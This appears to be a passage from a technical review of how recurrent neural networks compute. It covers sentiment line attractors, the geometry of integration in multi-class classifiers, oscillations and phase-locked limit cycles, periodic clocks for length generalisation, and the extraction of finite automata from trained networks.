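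In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) looked for this kind of change in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words of the test reviews lowered its accuracy by about 4%, so it uses word order. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they started from a state on the line, fed in the word, and measured how much B, the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input, changed. The largest changes came from words such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with a few odd ones such as "poisoning".

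Modifiers such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line, and it returns over the next five to ten steps. Until it does, other words affect the output differently. After "extremely", positive words count as more positive and negative words as more negative. After "not", positive words shift toward negative and negative words toward positive. Two directions account for 96.2% of the variation among the states that follow modifiers, with mean time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. "Zero" and "five", which matter mostly before "stars", move the state only along the faster one.

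To test this mechanism, the researchers removed the modifier directions from the hidden state at every step. In their example sentences, "not" and "extremely" stopped having an effect, but the network still added up sentiment. Over the whole test set, accuracy fell by about as much as it did when they shuffled the words. Removing three random directions made almost no difference. This is the best causal evidence in the sentiment work, because the intervention disabled only the function it was predicted to disable. None of the studies tested the line itself this way, for example by moving the state along it by a chosen amount and checking whether the output changed to match.

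Next they built the mechanism into the bag-of-words classifier by adding modifiers whose influence on later words fades exponentially. Some versions also weight words at the start and end of a review differently. The last column shows how much of the gap between the plain classifier and the GRU each version closes.

| Model | Accuracy on Yelp | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bag of words | 93.57% | 0% |
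| With start and end effects | 94.37% | 35% |
| With modifiers that rescale the existing word weights | 94.76% | 52% |
| With modifiers that have their own word weights | 95.40% | 81% |
| With start and end effects and modifiers with their own weights | 95.63% | 91% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 100% |

Accounting for modifiers raises accuracy by a little under two percentage points. The rule is short, but with the full vocabulary of 90,000 words, its largest version would have about 540,000 parameters. The researchers fitted these parameters to the reviews rather than copying them from the GRU. On IMDB, the largest version reaches 90.75% accuracy, more than a percentage point above the GRU, so it can't be an exact replica of that network.

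The start and end effects have separate causes. The GRU's initial state lies off the line in the same directions that "extremely" moves the state, which amplifies the first words. A word's effect on the output is large at first and then shrinks over about 50 tokens, so the last words count for more than they would if more text followed. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the modifier directions from the initial state, the GRU got 68 more test reviews wrong. When they added 50 padding tokens after each review, it got 20 more wrong. Both effects are tiny, since 68 reviews are 0.17% of the test set.

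The padding test comes closest to testing length generalisation, but it only lengthens the delay before the answer and adds no new evidence. Neither sentiment study reports a test on documents longer than those in training. The recovered mechanism implies that the middle of a review should matter more as the review gets longer, because the extra weight at the start and end covers a fixed number of words. This should hold at least until the slow decay along the line weakens the early words.

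### More than two classes

*The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) shows what replaces the line when there are more labels. In networks that sort news into three topics, the slow points form a flat triangle with a topic at each corner. The triangle has only two dimensions, although three separate running totals would need three. Two are enough because the networks turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 5, 3 and 2, for example, give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1. For N separate classes, the set of slow points has N − 1 dimensions, forming a triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four, and so on up to ten classes in an artificial language.

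When the labels are independent, the common level of the scores matters too. Networks that tagged comments with any combination of two emotions formed a square, and an artificial task with three independent labels produced a cube. Real comments with three emotion labels gave a mostly flat set rather than a cube. Aitken and colleagues suspect that very uneven label counts caused this, since they had to rebalance the two-label data to get the square.

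Networks can use fewer dimensions when the classes are related. Those that predict one to five stars use two dimensions instead of the four given by the N − 1 rule. The two dimensions correspond roughly to how favourable a word is and how strong it is. "Horrible" therefore has a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counts as evidence for three stars.

One can predict the number of dimensions from the training data without looking at a network. One counts how often each word occurs in each class, then uses a standard matrix decomposition to find how many independent patterns the counts contain. This gives two dimensions for three news topics and two for ratings from one to five stars, matching the trained networks. The word counts could have given the wrong number, so the result is more than a description of hidden states.

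The geometry also depends on training settings. A stronger penalty on large weights flattened the tetrahedron for four news topics into a square. Evidence for sport tends to be evidence against business (the correlation is −0.81), and in 26 of 30 networks these topics sat at opposite corners. In the other four, the opposite corners held sport and science/technology, the pair with the next strongest negative correlation. With star ratings, a strong enough penalty shrank the plane to a line and then to a point. Networks with only a point had no memory that lasted the length of a review, but they still did better than chance, and Aitken and colleagues could not explain how.

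### Why this task suits the method

Adding up word weights suits fixed-point analysis about as well as any task could. The running total must hold steady between informative words, so the state stays near slow points. Most words change the state little, so the input is usually close to the value held constant in the search. Because addition is linear, a linear approximation can separate the contributions of individual words. Negation is not linear, but it moves the state off the line only briefly. Word counts also give the analyst a good idea of what to look for before the search begins.

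Aitken and colleagues say that adding evidence is not enough for translation or for predicting the next word. The later *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend* (2021) studies tasks like translation, in which the network turns one sequence into another. It analyses three architectures to find out how they form attention, a mechanism that lets a network use particular input words at each step of the output. A single running total cannot do this, because the network has to find the right word as well as weigh the evidence. The sentiment line is still a standard example in the field, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites it among the lessons from recurrent networks.

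In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) tested the method more directly on another language task. They trained small networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven types, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The N − 1 rule predicts six dimensions, but some networks used fewer without losing accuracy. The search also found a few separate attractors with saddles between them, rather than a continuous set of slow points. A GRU with 16 units had only three attractors.

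The search found only three attractors in that GRU, but its final states form seven clusters, one for each type of request. Three attractors cannot store seven answers, so the network must give some of its answers before its state has settled. If the search found every attractor and the state always comes to rest, the GRU would give at most three different answers after running long enough without further input, but Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues did not test this.

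## Detecting oscillations and deciding whether the computation uses them

A fixed-point search describes a network by the states that its dynamics leave unchanged. Some trained networks never settle into such a state and instead oscillate for as long as they run. The oscillation may be part of the computation or a by-product. Linearising the dynamics can reveal the oscillation, but an analyst has to perturb the network while it runs to find out whether the computation depends on it.

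### Reading a rotation from an eigenvalue

Complex eigenvalues of a Jacobian come in pairs, re^{iω} and re^{−iω}, and each pair corresponds to a plane in the state space. Each step rotates a small deviation in that plane by ω radians and scales it by r, though the path may be an ellipse rather than a circle. A full turn takes 2π/ω steps. For a pair written as a ± bi, r = √(a² + b²) and ω is the angle of the point (a, b). For example, the pair 0.6 ± 0.8i has r = 1 and ω ≈ 0.93, so the deviation completes a turn about every 6.8 steps.

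The rotation fades if the eigenvalue's magnitude r is below 1, persists if r is 1, and grows if r is above 1. At an angle of ω = 0.2 radians per step, a full turn takes 31 steps. With r = 0.98, the time constant is about 50 steps, so the state completes only 1.6 turns in that time, which hardly counts as an oscillation. With r = 0.999, the time constant is about 1,000 steps, and the state completes 32 turns.

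Complex eigenvalues alone are weak evidence of a learned oscillation. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers has on average about 25 real eigenvalues, so a network initialized with such a matrix has nearly all complex eigenvalues before training. A complex pair is worth examining if its modulus r is close to or above 1.

A negative real eigenvalue corresponds to ω = π, where the state switches sides of the fixed point at every step. The one-unit network does this if its weight is −2 instead of 2, giving h → −tanh(2h). Its only fixed point is 0, where the slope is −2. A small deviation changes sign and doubles at each step until the squashing function stops its growth, and the network ends up alternating between 0.957 and −0.957. The eigenvalue at 0 gives the correct period of two steps, but not the oscillation's size or whether it is stable.

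The product of the slopes at all the states of a cycle determines whether the cycle is stable. Here the slope is about −0.17 at both states and the product is 0.028, so a small disturbance shrinks about 36-fold in every round. With many units, one multiplies the Jacobians in order around the cycle instead. The eigenvalues of their product are called Floquet multipliers, and a cycle of separate states like this one is stable if they all have absolute value below 1.

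### What keeps the state turning

Several kinds of system can produce much the same loop over a short run. Suppose the state is a point in a plane that turns by a fixed angle at each step, and let ρ be its distance from the centre. The rule ρ → 0.95ρ gives a fading spiral. The rule ρ → ρ gives a neutral rotation, in which a loop of any size persists. The rule ρ → ρ + 0.1ρ(1 − ρ²) gives a limit cycle at ρ = 1. If a push moves the state from ρ = 1 to 1.5, then ten steps later ρ is 0.90 and still falling in the spiral, 1.5 in the neutral rotation, and 1.03 in the limit cycle.

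Noise can keep a fading spiral going indefinitely. With r = 0.98 and ω = 0.2, for example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate at every step keeps each coordinate swinging with a standard deviation of about 0.5, although the system's only attractor is a point. Halving the noise halves the swings, and if the noise stops, they shrink to 2% of their size within 200 steps. A limit cycle stays roughly the same size when the noise is reduced.

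| Kind of oscillation | After a small push | Without noise | Without a rhythmic input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading spiral | Returns to a point | Fades | Fades |
| Neutral rotation | Stays on a loop of a new size | Continues | Continues |
| Limit cycle | Returns to the same loop, usually earlier or later than before | Continues | Continues |
| Noise-sustained cycle | Drifts back to its usual range | Stops | Continues while the noise lasts |
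| Cycle locked to an input rhythm | Returns to the same loop and the same timing | Continues | Stops or loses its timing |

Removing an input can mislead, because some networks, such as Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network, generate a rhythm only while a constant input is present. Replacing a rhythmic input with its average, rather than with zero, removes the external rhythm but keeps the constant drive. In other networks, the constant input suppresses the oscillation. *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* describes networks trained on a timing task with a cue that switches on and off. Their state settled on a limit cycle when the cue was off, and a strong fixed point pulled it away when the cue was on. Limit cycles were prominent only in networks trained with a procedure called shaping, so the task alone did not determine whether a network oscillated.

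The timing of an oscillation needs a separate test. A push along a smooth limit cycle moves the state ahead or behind, and the shift persists because the dynamics don't pull the state toward any particular point on the loop. The phase, or position along the loop, can therefore store a value. Noise gradually shifts the phase, but an external rhythm can prevent this drift.

### A memory stored as a phase

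In *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles*, Pals, Macke and Barak (2024) trained networks on a task that requires this kind of locking. Each trial lasted 0.8 seconds. The network received a reference rhythm of roughly 7 to 9 cycles per second, taken from recordings of rat brains and starting at a random phase. After 0.125 to 0.25 seconds, one of two stimuli appeared for 0.125 to 0.175 seconds. From then on, the network had to produce an oscillation whose phase relative to the reference showed which stimulus had appeared. The two correct phases were half a cycle apart.

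The networks had 512 units and a recurrent weight matrix of rank two, which made their behaviour much easier to analyse. After training, the researchers replaced the recorded rhythm with a pure sine wave. Three numbers then describe the whole system, two for the network's internal state and one for the phase of the sine wave.

Pals and colleagues kept the input oscillating rather than holding it constant, because the memory depends on the rhythm. They treated one full period of the reference as a single step. They started the network at a given reference phase, ran it until that phase recurred, and recorded the new state. This defines an update map, called a Poincaré map, whose fixed points are cycles of the network. The eigenvalues of the map's Jacobian at a fixed point are the Floquet multipliers of that cycle.

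Sixteen starting states all converged to one of two cycles, and both are stable, as their multipliers show. Each cycle holds one of the memories. When the researchers kept a stimulus on and increased its strength, the cycle for the other stimulus eventually became unstable, leaving only the correct cycle stable. Both cycles are stable again once the stimulus ends, but the network is already on the correct one.

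A toy model shows how two oscillators can store a bit. Let ψ be the phase of the network minus the phase of the reference, and suppose that

dψ/dt = δ − k sin 2ψ

where k is the strength of the coupling and δ is the difference between the network's own frequency and that of the reference. If δ is zero, ψ settles at 0 or at π, which are half a cycle apart. A stimulus that adds the term −s sin ψ makes the memory at π unstable once s exceeds 2k.

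If δ is larger than k, ψ cannot settle. With k = 5 and δ = 5.1 radians per second, ψ lingers and then slips by half a cycle about every 3.1 seconds. The two memories differ by half a cycle, so each slip would change the network's answer. A 0.8-second trial could easily end before a slip occurs.

Pals and colleagues mapped the corresponding limits in their trained network by varying the frequency and amplitude of the reference well beyond the training range. The network had two stable cycles only at certain combinations of frequency and amplitude. With a slow reference, for example, it kept its memory only if the amplitude was also low. At some combinations, the network completed two or four cycles for each cycle of the reference and could still store one bit.

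In training, the network had to hold its answer for at most 0.55 seconds after the stimulus, or about four cycles. Because the multipliers are stable, it should be able to hold the answer indefinitely if the reference stays in a suitable range and the noise is not too strong. The researchers followed the trajectories for 13 cycles, about three times as long as training required, and both memories persisted.

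Pals and colleagues also tested whether a shorter description could replace the network. They extracted the function by which the reference oscillation speeds up or slows down the internal one, then simulated only the two phases. The simulation had two stable trajectories close to the network's own. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a plot of loops would be, because two phases and a coupling function reproduced the behavior of the 512-unit network. The account of the wiring is less secure, because networks with weights drawn at random from a statistical summary of the trained weights did not reliably work. The researchers instead designed a simplified version by hand, with one group of units to generate the rhythm and two to couple it to the reference.

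Some networks that learned the task stored the stimulus in the average activity of their units (a rate code) rather than in their phase. In these networks, each stimulus pushed a different set of units to the flat end of their tanh function, where they had little influence on the output. The remaining units passed on the reference rhythm, either unchanged or inverted, and the output still oscillated at the correct phase. To tell the two solutions apart, one can average each unit's activity over a whole cycle. If the averages still reveal the stimulus, the network has a rate code available, whether or not its phases also carry the stimulus.

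The training setup and the initial weights influenced which solution the networks learned. Pals and colleagues focused on the phase code because they wanted to explain it, and in networks without the rank restriction they penalized average activity to avoid the rate code. Their results show that networks can store a bit in a phase, but not that they usually do. *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly* also reports that networks trained on one memory task can develop stable fixed points, limit cycles or both.

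Even when the phase of firing varies with the stored item, the code may not be the expected one. In an influential model of memory for sequences, a neuron fires at successively later phases for the first, second and third items. *Phase of firing does not reflect temporal order in sequence memory* tested this idea in human recordings and in networks trained to remember four items in order. The phase at which the trained units were active varied with an item's position, but the phases did not follow the order of the items.

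### Orbits that only noise sustains

In Pals and colleagues' task, the correct answer was an oscillation. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, found oscillations in RNNs whose task does not require any. A hidden Markov model is a random process whose hidden state may change at each step, with fixed probabilities. At each step it also emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on the current state. The simplest model they used as a target has two states. Each has a 5% chance per step of switching to the other and emits its own symbol 99% of the time.

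The networks received only random noise as input, and training adjusted them until batches of their output sequences resembled batches from the target process. Most of the analysis concerns networks with 150 units and 100 noise inputs. Torre and colleagues found a single fixed point in these networks, although one might expect one attractor per hidden state, with noise moving the network between them. Without input, the network's state converged to the fixed point from every random start they tried. With noise, the state followed a closed orbit, always in the same direction. It moved slowly through one region for each of the two main symbols and quickly between those regions.

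They divided the orbit by the average number of steps before the most likely output changes, which is more than eight in the slow regions, called clusters, and fewer than two in the crossings. "Kick zones", where the Jacobian has a few unstable directions, lie between the clusters and the crossings. They then ran the network 30 times from the same state with different noise. Runs that started in a crossing stayed close together, while runs that started in a cluster spread out. Noise therefore determines when the network switches but has little effect on the path it takes while switching.

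The fixed point explains little about the orbit, so Torre and colleagues count unstable directions from the Jacobian at each state. They convert each eigenvalue λ to (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) and look at the sign of the result's real part. The printed formula probably contains a sign error, because it turns 0.5, a contracting eigenvalue, into 3, which is on the side they label as expanding. Checking whether |λ| exceeds 1 gives the same information without the conversion.

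Two groups of three units trigger the crossings, one group for each direction. The input to these "kick neurons" is strongly negative in a cluster, close to zero in the kick zone and positive during the crossing. Their activation function outputs zero for any negative input, so they are silent in the cluster, but a little noise can switch them on in the kick zone. Kick neurons excite others in their own group and inhibit the opposite group. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 units, accumulate the noise and pass it to the kick neurons.

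Torre and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the two-state network. They multiplied the activity of the kick neurons by 0 or 2 and, in separate runs, did the same to the noise that reaches these neurons through the larger populations. They compared each altered run with an unaltered one that had the same starting state and noise. The comparisons covered 60 steps, during which the target process would switch about three times on average. The state stayed in its cluster when the factor was 0, and crossed but overshot the opposite cluster when it was 2. Altering other units instead did not disrupt the switching.

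The interventions are good evidence that these few units start the crossings. The learning history also supports a role for the orbit: early in training the network had only its fixed point, and the orbit appeared at about the same time as a second drop in the training loss. It is less clear that the network switches as randomly as its target. In a two-state process with a 5% chance of switching at each step, stays last 20 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 19.5, so very short and very long stays are both common. A network that always switched after exactly 20 steps would have the same switching rate. Torre and colleagues describe the network's alternation as quasi-periodic, and three of their four measures of success (symbol frequencies, how often one symbol follows another, and the rate of change) cannot be used to tell this from random switching. The fourth, a distance between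 whole sequences, can in principle, and on that measure the networks came close to the target. A histogram of stay lengths would be a more direct check.

Their claim that the radius of the orbit grows in proportion to the variance of the noise is also doubtful. Their published update rule is piecewise linear and has no constant term, so if the network starts from a state of zero, doubling every input exactly doubles every later state. The radius should therefore grow in proportion to the standard deviation, which means that quadrupling the variance should only double the radius. The timing of the switches should not depend on the noise level. The reported scaling could still be right if the trained networks contained constant terms that the equation leaves out.

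### Clocks with known periods

Neither study shows what happens when a network uses a cycle to keep its place in a long input. He and Wu (2027) examine this in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, using a model whose cycles they designed themselves. Because the cycles were not learned, the model is not evidence that networks discover periodic codes. But the periods are known exactly, so one can compare the model's failures on long inputs with a precise prediction.

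Each clock in the model consists of several rings that advance together. A ring of period 3 and a ring of period 4 have 12 joint positions. If both start at 0, they are at 1 and 3 after 7 steps and return there after 19. If no two periods share a factor, the number of joint positions is the product of the periods. Rings of 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 can therefore distinguish 15,015 moments with only 39 units, the sum of the periods.

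The learned part is a 256-unit GRU controller that determines how three such clocks move. At every step the model stores a record labelled with the clocks' current positions. It can look up the latest record made when a clock was at a given position. The controller receives the record but never the position.

He and Wu trained the model on strings of up to 40 symbols, using rings of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, whose product is 2,310. After training, they replaced these with rings of 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 without retraining the controller. All three models trained to reverse a string were correct on every string sampled up to 15,015 symbols, about 375 times the longest training string. So were two of the three models trained to write a string out twice. The test used only eight random strings at each length.

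The models learned how to use their clocks during training. In every model trained to reverse strings, a clock moves forward one position for each symbol the model reads and back one for each symbol it writes. This procedure determines which errors the model makes when a string has more symbols than the clock has positions. Suppose the clock has three positions and the string is ABCDE. The model stores A and D at one position, and B and E at another. When it writes the string backwards, it correctly produces E, D and C. It then returns to the positions where it stored B and A, but retrieves the more recent symbols, E and D, so the output is EDCED.

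This confusion of moments one full period apart is called aliasing. For a clock with L positions and a string of n random bits, where n is greater than L, the first L answers are correct, and each of the others is correct half the time by chance. The expected accuracy is therefore

(L + ½(n − L))/n

which is 75% at twice the range and approaches 50% for very long strings. He and Wu compared this curve with the reversal models in 81 combinations of model, clock and length, and the average difference was 0.27 percentage points. Nobody had to fit anything to the long strings to get the curve. According to He and Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) also observed copying up to the product of the periods in transformers whose position code consists of rotations with periods 5, 7, 11 and 13. They copied strings of up to 5,005 symbols.

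The product of the periods does not always give the length at which errors begin. Fifteen models, on various tasks, made errors at some tested length. Their first errors appeared between 0.50 and 1.10 times L. Some models, for example, moved a clock two positions per answer and so used up its range early. To predict the failure length, an analyst needs to know both the clock's period and how the controller moves the clock.

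He and Wu also devised a test of whether a model depends on its absolute position in a cycle. They let the controller see the clock positions, retrained it, and then shifted all the clocks and their reset position by the same amount. On reversal, duplication and a stack task, at most 0.05% of the answers changed, so the controller was using only the match between positions. They also applied the test to models whose controller received a plain step counter. In an arithmetic task, moving the counter to values typical of longer strings changed 33% to 55% of the answers on strings of 31 to 40 symbols, showing the weakness without testing long strings. Those models did fail at length 500, with accuracies of 29% to 67%.

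### What a period allows at any length

A cycle counts exactly modulo its period, so it cannot distinguish counts that differ by a whole number of periods. For some tasks this is enough at any length. In the one-unit network that alternates between 0.957 and −0.957, the sign of the state always gives whether the number of steps is even or odd. Similarly, a six-state cycle can track a count modulo 2, 3 or 6 indefinitely, because those numbers divide six. It cannot track a count modulo 4, because counts of 1 and 7 leave it in the same state but have remainders of 1 and 3 when divided by 4. Reversing an arbitrary string requires distinguishing every position, so any fixed set of cycles fails once the string is long enough.

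This exactness also requires the period to be a whole number of steps. Suppose a network counts modulo 7 with a neutral rotation whose period is 7.01 instead of 7. Its phase error grows at every step and after about 350 steps exceeds half the distance between neighbouring counts, so the network starts giving wrong remainders. A test on strings of 40 symbols would not reveal the problem. If the ring has seven separate attractors instead, the state settles into the nearest one after each move, which removes the small error before the next move.

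He and Wu's experiments show how much those separate attractors matter. When they kept the clocks blurred, so that a lookup averaged over nearby positions, every model still fitted its training strings, but at length 500 accuracy on the tasks that require looking back fell to between 48% and 71%. They also built the rings from simulated neurons and added noise. Clocks without separate attractors slipped in 12% of steps at the highest noise level, while clocks with them did not slip in 32,000 steps.

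## Extracting a finite automaton and knowing when it holds at any length

A ring with separate attractors works as a finite automaton. He and Wu designed their rings, so they knew the states in advance. In a trained network, an analyst has to recover the states from the hidden vectors and then decide whether the recovered automaton describes the network on all strings or only on strings like those used to recover it.

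### The procedure

One of the simplest versions comes from van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*:

1. Run the network on every string in a chosen set, and label each hidden state with the string that led to it.
2. Treat two hidden states as one if the distance between them is below a tolerance.
3. From each state, apply the update map once for each input symbol and record which state the result belongs to.
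4. Record the network's output at each state.
5. Minimise the resulting machine with Hopcroft's algorithm, which returns the smallest automaton that gives the same outputs on every string.

Merging is valid because the next hidden state depends only on the current one and the input. If two strings lead to exactly the same hidden state, the network will produce the same outputs for any input that follows.

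Hopcroft's algorithm first groups the states by their output. It then splits any group in which the same symbol takes some states to one group and others to a different group, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. Suppose a machine counts ones modulo 4 and outputs 1 only when the remainder is 0. The initial groups are {0} and {1, 2, 3}. The symbol 1 takes state 3 to the first group but keeps 1 and 2 in the second, so 3 splits off. State 2 then splits from 1 because it leads to 3, so all four states remain. If the same machine outputs only whether the count is odd, the initial groups are {0, 2} and {1, 3}. The symbol 1 takes every member of each group to the other group, so nothing splits and two states are enough. The algorithm can therefore determine whether two states of a finite machine are the same in the sense that Kolen recalled, which observations of a network cannot do.

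### Deciding which hidden states are the same

Older methods fix how hidden states are grouped before extraction starts. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided each unit's range into equal intervals. With 50 units and two intervals each, this gives 2⁵⁰ cells, about a million billion. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried this method on networks of this size and larger in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). After 1,000 seconds it had not produced a complete automaton, and the partial ones often had over 60,000 states. K-means clustering instead sorts the hidden states into k groups of nearby points, but the analyst has to choose k.

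*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) describes a method that starts from a tree with one state for every prefix of a few hundred short strings. It merges two states if the network accepts both prefixes or rejects both, and the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors exceeds 1 − κ, where κ is the tolerance. Merrill and Tsilivis tested the method on the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small regular languages over two letters. With κ = 0.01 and 300 strings, it found the right automaton for six of them in every run and for the seventh in three runs out of five. A k-means baseline also got the same six right, but its automaton for the seventh agreed with the network on only 57% of test strings, close to guessing.

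The choice of κ had a large effect. For the language of strings that repeat "ab", κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the resulting machine accepted only the empty string. At 0.4 the machine was correct and almost minimal. At 0.01 it was correct but had many duplicate states, which minimisation then reduced to two.

So a loose tolerance merges states that should stay separate, while a strict one leaves duplicates that minimisation can usually remove. But if the tolerance is so strict that no branches merge, the machine remains a tree, which minimisation can't turn into a machine with loops. A loose tolerance can also add spurious states. If a group mixes hidden states with different successors, the recorded transition depends on which member the analyst followed, and Weiss and colleagues point out that the resulting complexity can survive minimisation. Grouping by closeness can also join two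 hidden states that are far apart if a chain of small steps connects them.

Merrill and Tsilivis justify a small κ by noting that when a tanh network has large weights, every component of its hidden state is close to 1 or −1. With 100 units, two states that differ in a single component then have a cosine of 0.98, so κ = 0.01 keeps them apart. However, comparing states by cosine would merge those that differ only in length.

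Weiss and colleagues start with a very small automaton and add states only when a particular string requires them. They use L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. The first is whether a string belongs to the language, which they answer by running the network on it. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct, which they answer by comparing it with a second automaton built from a coarse partition of the hidden states. If the two automata disagree, they run the network on the relevant strings, which gives either a counterexample to the proposal or a reason to split one cell of the partition.

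They trained networks of up to 500 units per layer on random automata with ten states and three letters. Most extractions gave 10 or 11 states, and the extracted automata agreed with the networks on about 99.9% of random strings of length 1,000. The search for counterexamples also exposed networks that had learned the wrong rule. One network correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as valid or invalid email addresses, but within seconds the method found that it accepted "25.net". The method did not extract a small automaton from this network, and its last complete proposal had 134 states and classified the training strings almost at random. Even when the two automata agree, the network may still differ from them.

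Longer training can make extraction easier. Merrill and Tsilivis trained networks that made no errors on held-out strings after one or two epochs. When they kept training, the extracted automata had fewer states before minimisation, and for one of the harder languages, extraction needed far fewer strings to recover the correct automaton. They suggested that training itself merges states.

### How a parity network forms its automaton

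Van Rossem and Saxe studied this merging in a network that learns streaming parity. In this task, the network reads zeros and ones and outputs 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 otherwise. The network had one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Its training set contained every string of up to ten symbols, about 2,000 strings. The weights started small, and training used plain gradient descent without regularisation. The error fell to zero on the training strings and also on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, although the training objective did not penalise mistakes after the tenth symbol.

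An automaton was extracted after every epoch, with a tolerance of 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden states. It began with a few states and arbitrary outputs, then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training string, by which point the network had memorised its examples. When the training error reached zero, branches began to merge, until every transition led to a state already in the machine. The error on longer strings then dropped at all tested lengths at once. The final automaton had far more than two states, but Hopcroft's algorithm reduced it to the two-state parity machine. The average distance between hidden states rose throughout training, so the branches did not merge simply because all the hidden states had moved closer together and fallen within a fixed tolerance.

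To explain the merging, they consider two strings with nearby hidden states and the N continuations that follow both strings in the training data. If both strings require the same output after every continuation, any difference between the network's predictions for them is an error. Gradient descent can reduce it by moving the hidden states together or by flattening the output map between them, so that their difference stops mattering. With the hidden states and output maps treated as free to change, and the maps approximated as linear, the final squared distance between the two states is

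D = ½A + √(¼A² + B²)

where

A = d₀ − (Nτ_y/τ_h)s₀

B² = (Nτ_y/τ_h) × (mean squared difference between the required outputs)

Here d₀ is the initial squared distance between the states. The steepness s₀ is the initial mean squared difference between their predictions, divided by d₀. τ_y/τ_h is how fast training moves the hidden states relative to how fast it changes the output map.

The states merge completely only if B is zero and A is negative. B is zero when the two strings require the same outputs after every continuation. A compares the distance between the states with the steepness of the output map. It stays constant during training in this model, so the outcome depends on which quantity would reach zero first. Suppose d₀ = 0.04, s₀ = 1 and Nτ_y/τ_h = 0.01. Then A = 0.03, and the output map becomes flat while the states are still 0.17 apart. With ten times as many continuations, A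 = −0.06 and the states merge.

The initial weights matter because they determine how close the states start. If each application of the update map shrinks distances by an average factor G, the condition for merging becomes roughly

C < N·G^(n−m)

where m is the length of the shorter string, n is the length of the shortest continuation and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. Since G is below 1, smaller weights and more data favour merging. Longer strings also merge more easily at a given N. In the parity data, each extra symbol in the strings roughly halves N, so longer strings have an advantage only if G is below about one half. In the experiment, only strings above a minimum length merged, and some eligible pairs never did, which accounts for the duplicate states.

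All 103,460 pairs of strings that merged agreed on all future outputs, as the condition requires. This is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because the merged pairs had to agree if the network had no training error. Nearly identical hidden states give nearly identical outputs, so such a network can't have merged an odd string with an even one, and two strings with the same parity also agree after every shared continuation.

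Better evidence comes from varying the amount of training data and the initial weight scale. Every network fitted its training strings, but accuracy on strings of length 100 went from 50% (chance) to 100% across a sharp boundary. Networks with enough data and small enough initial weights generalised, while the others kept a tree. The theory predicts that more data and smaller initial weights favour generalisation, but it can't predict where the boundary lies because the constant C is unknown.

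The simplest version of the theory doesn't explain why the tree grows first, because it only allows two states that should merge to move closer together. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore extended it to let the two states move at different speeds. A longer string passes through the update map more often, so training moves its hidden state faster, and the pair can separate before it merges. In the experiment, pairs of strings with very different lengths separated first more often. The tree and the later merging also appeared with tanh units and on tasks defined by random automata of up to seven states.

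### Why a closed automaton covers every length

An automaton is closed if every transition from a recorded state leads to a recorded state. If the merged hidden states coincide exactly, a closed automaton describes the network on strings of any length, since no string can lead out of it. This does not show that the network's outputs are correct.

Van Rossem and Saxe state that the learned automaton must match the task if the training data include all strings no longer than the number of states in the task's automaton. For parity that length is two, which is too short. A machine could have a separate state for every string of up to two symbols and never leave the state it reaches after two. It is closed and can give the right parity for all those strings, but it gets 001 wrong because it stays in the state for 00.

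The automaton extracted from the parity network is correct at any length if it is closed, every state contains at least one training string of nine symbols or fewer, and the network makes no training errors. Adding a 0 or a 1 to such a string gives another training string, so training has covered every transition. With no training errors, every 1 must switch the output and every 0 must preserve it. In tasks where the output doesn't reveal the state, comparing automata requires longer strings. Two automata with p and q states are equivalent if they agree on all strings of up to p + q − 2 symbols.

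In practice, the analyst merges hidden states that are close but not identical. Whether they stay close depends on the update map. If it enlarges differences by 10% per step, a difference of 0.01 grows to 1 within 49 steps. If it shrinks them by 10% and each step adds a new error of at most 0.01, the total error never exceeds 0.1.

To prove that an extracted automaton holds at every length, one can draw a region around each state and check two conditions. For each symbol, the update map must take the whole region strictly inside the region of the next state, and the output must be the same throughout each region. The proof tolerates rounding errors smaller than the gap between the mapped region and the boundary of the next one. Van Rossem and Saxe merge states by distance and don't check these conditions. Their test on 10,000 symbols is strong evidence, but it can't exclude a very slow drift.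 A state that moves towards the wrong state by a hundred-thousandth of the original distance at each step would be only 10% of the way there after 10,000 steps, and would cross the midpoint after 50,000.

### Correcting errors or carrying them forward

A network can store parity in two attractors. Suppose the symbol 0 applies h → tanh(2h), the one-bit memory from earlier, and the symbol 1 applies h → −tanh(2h). The hidden state is then 0.957 for one parity and −0.957 for the other. If an error moves the state 0.1 towards zero, the error shrinks to 0.02 after one step and to less than 0.004 after two, whichever symbols arrive.

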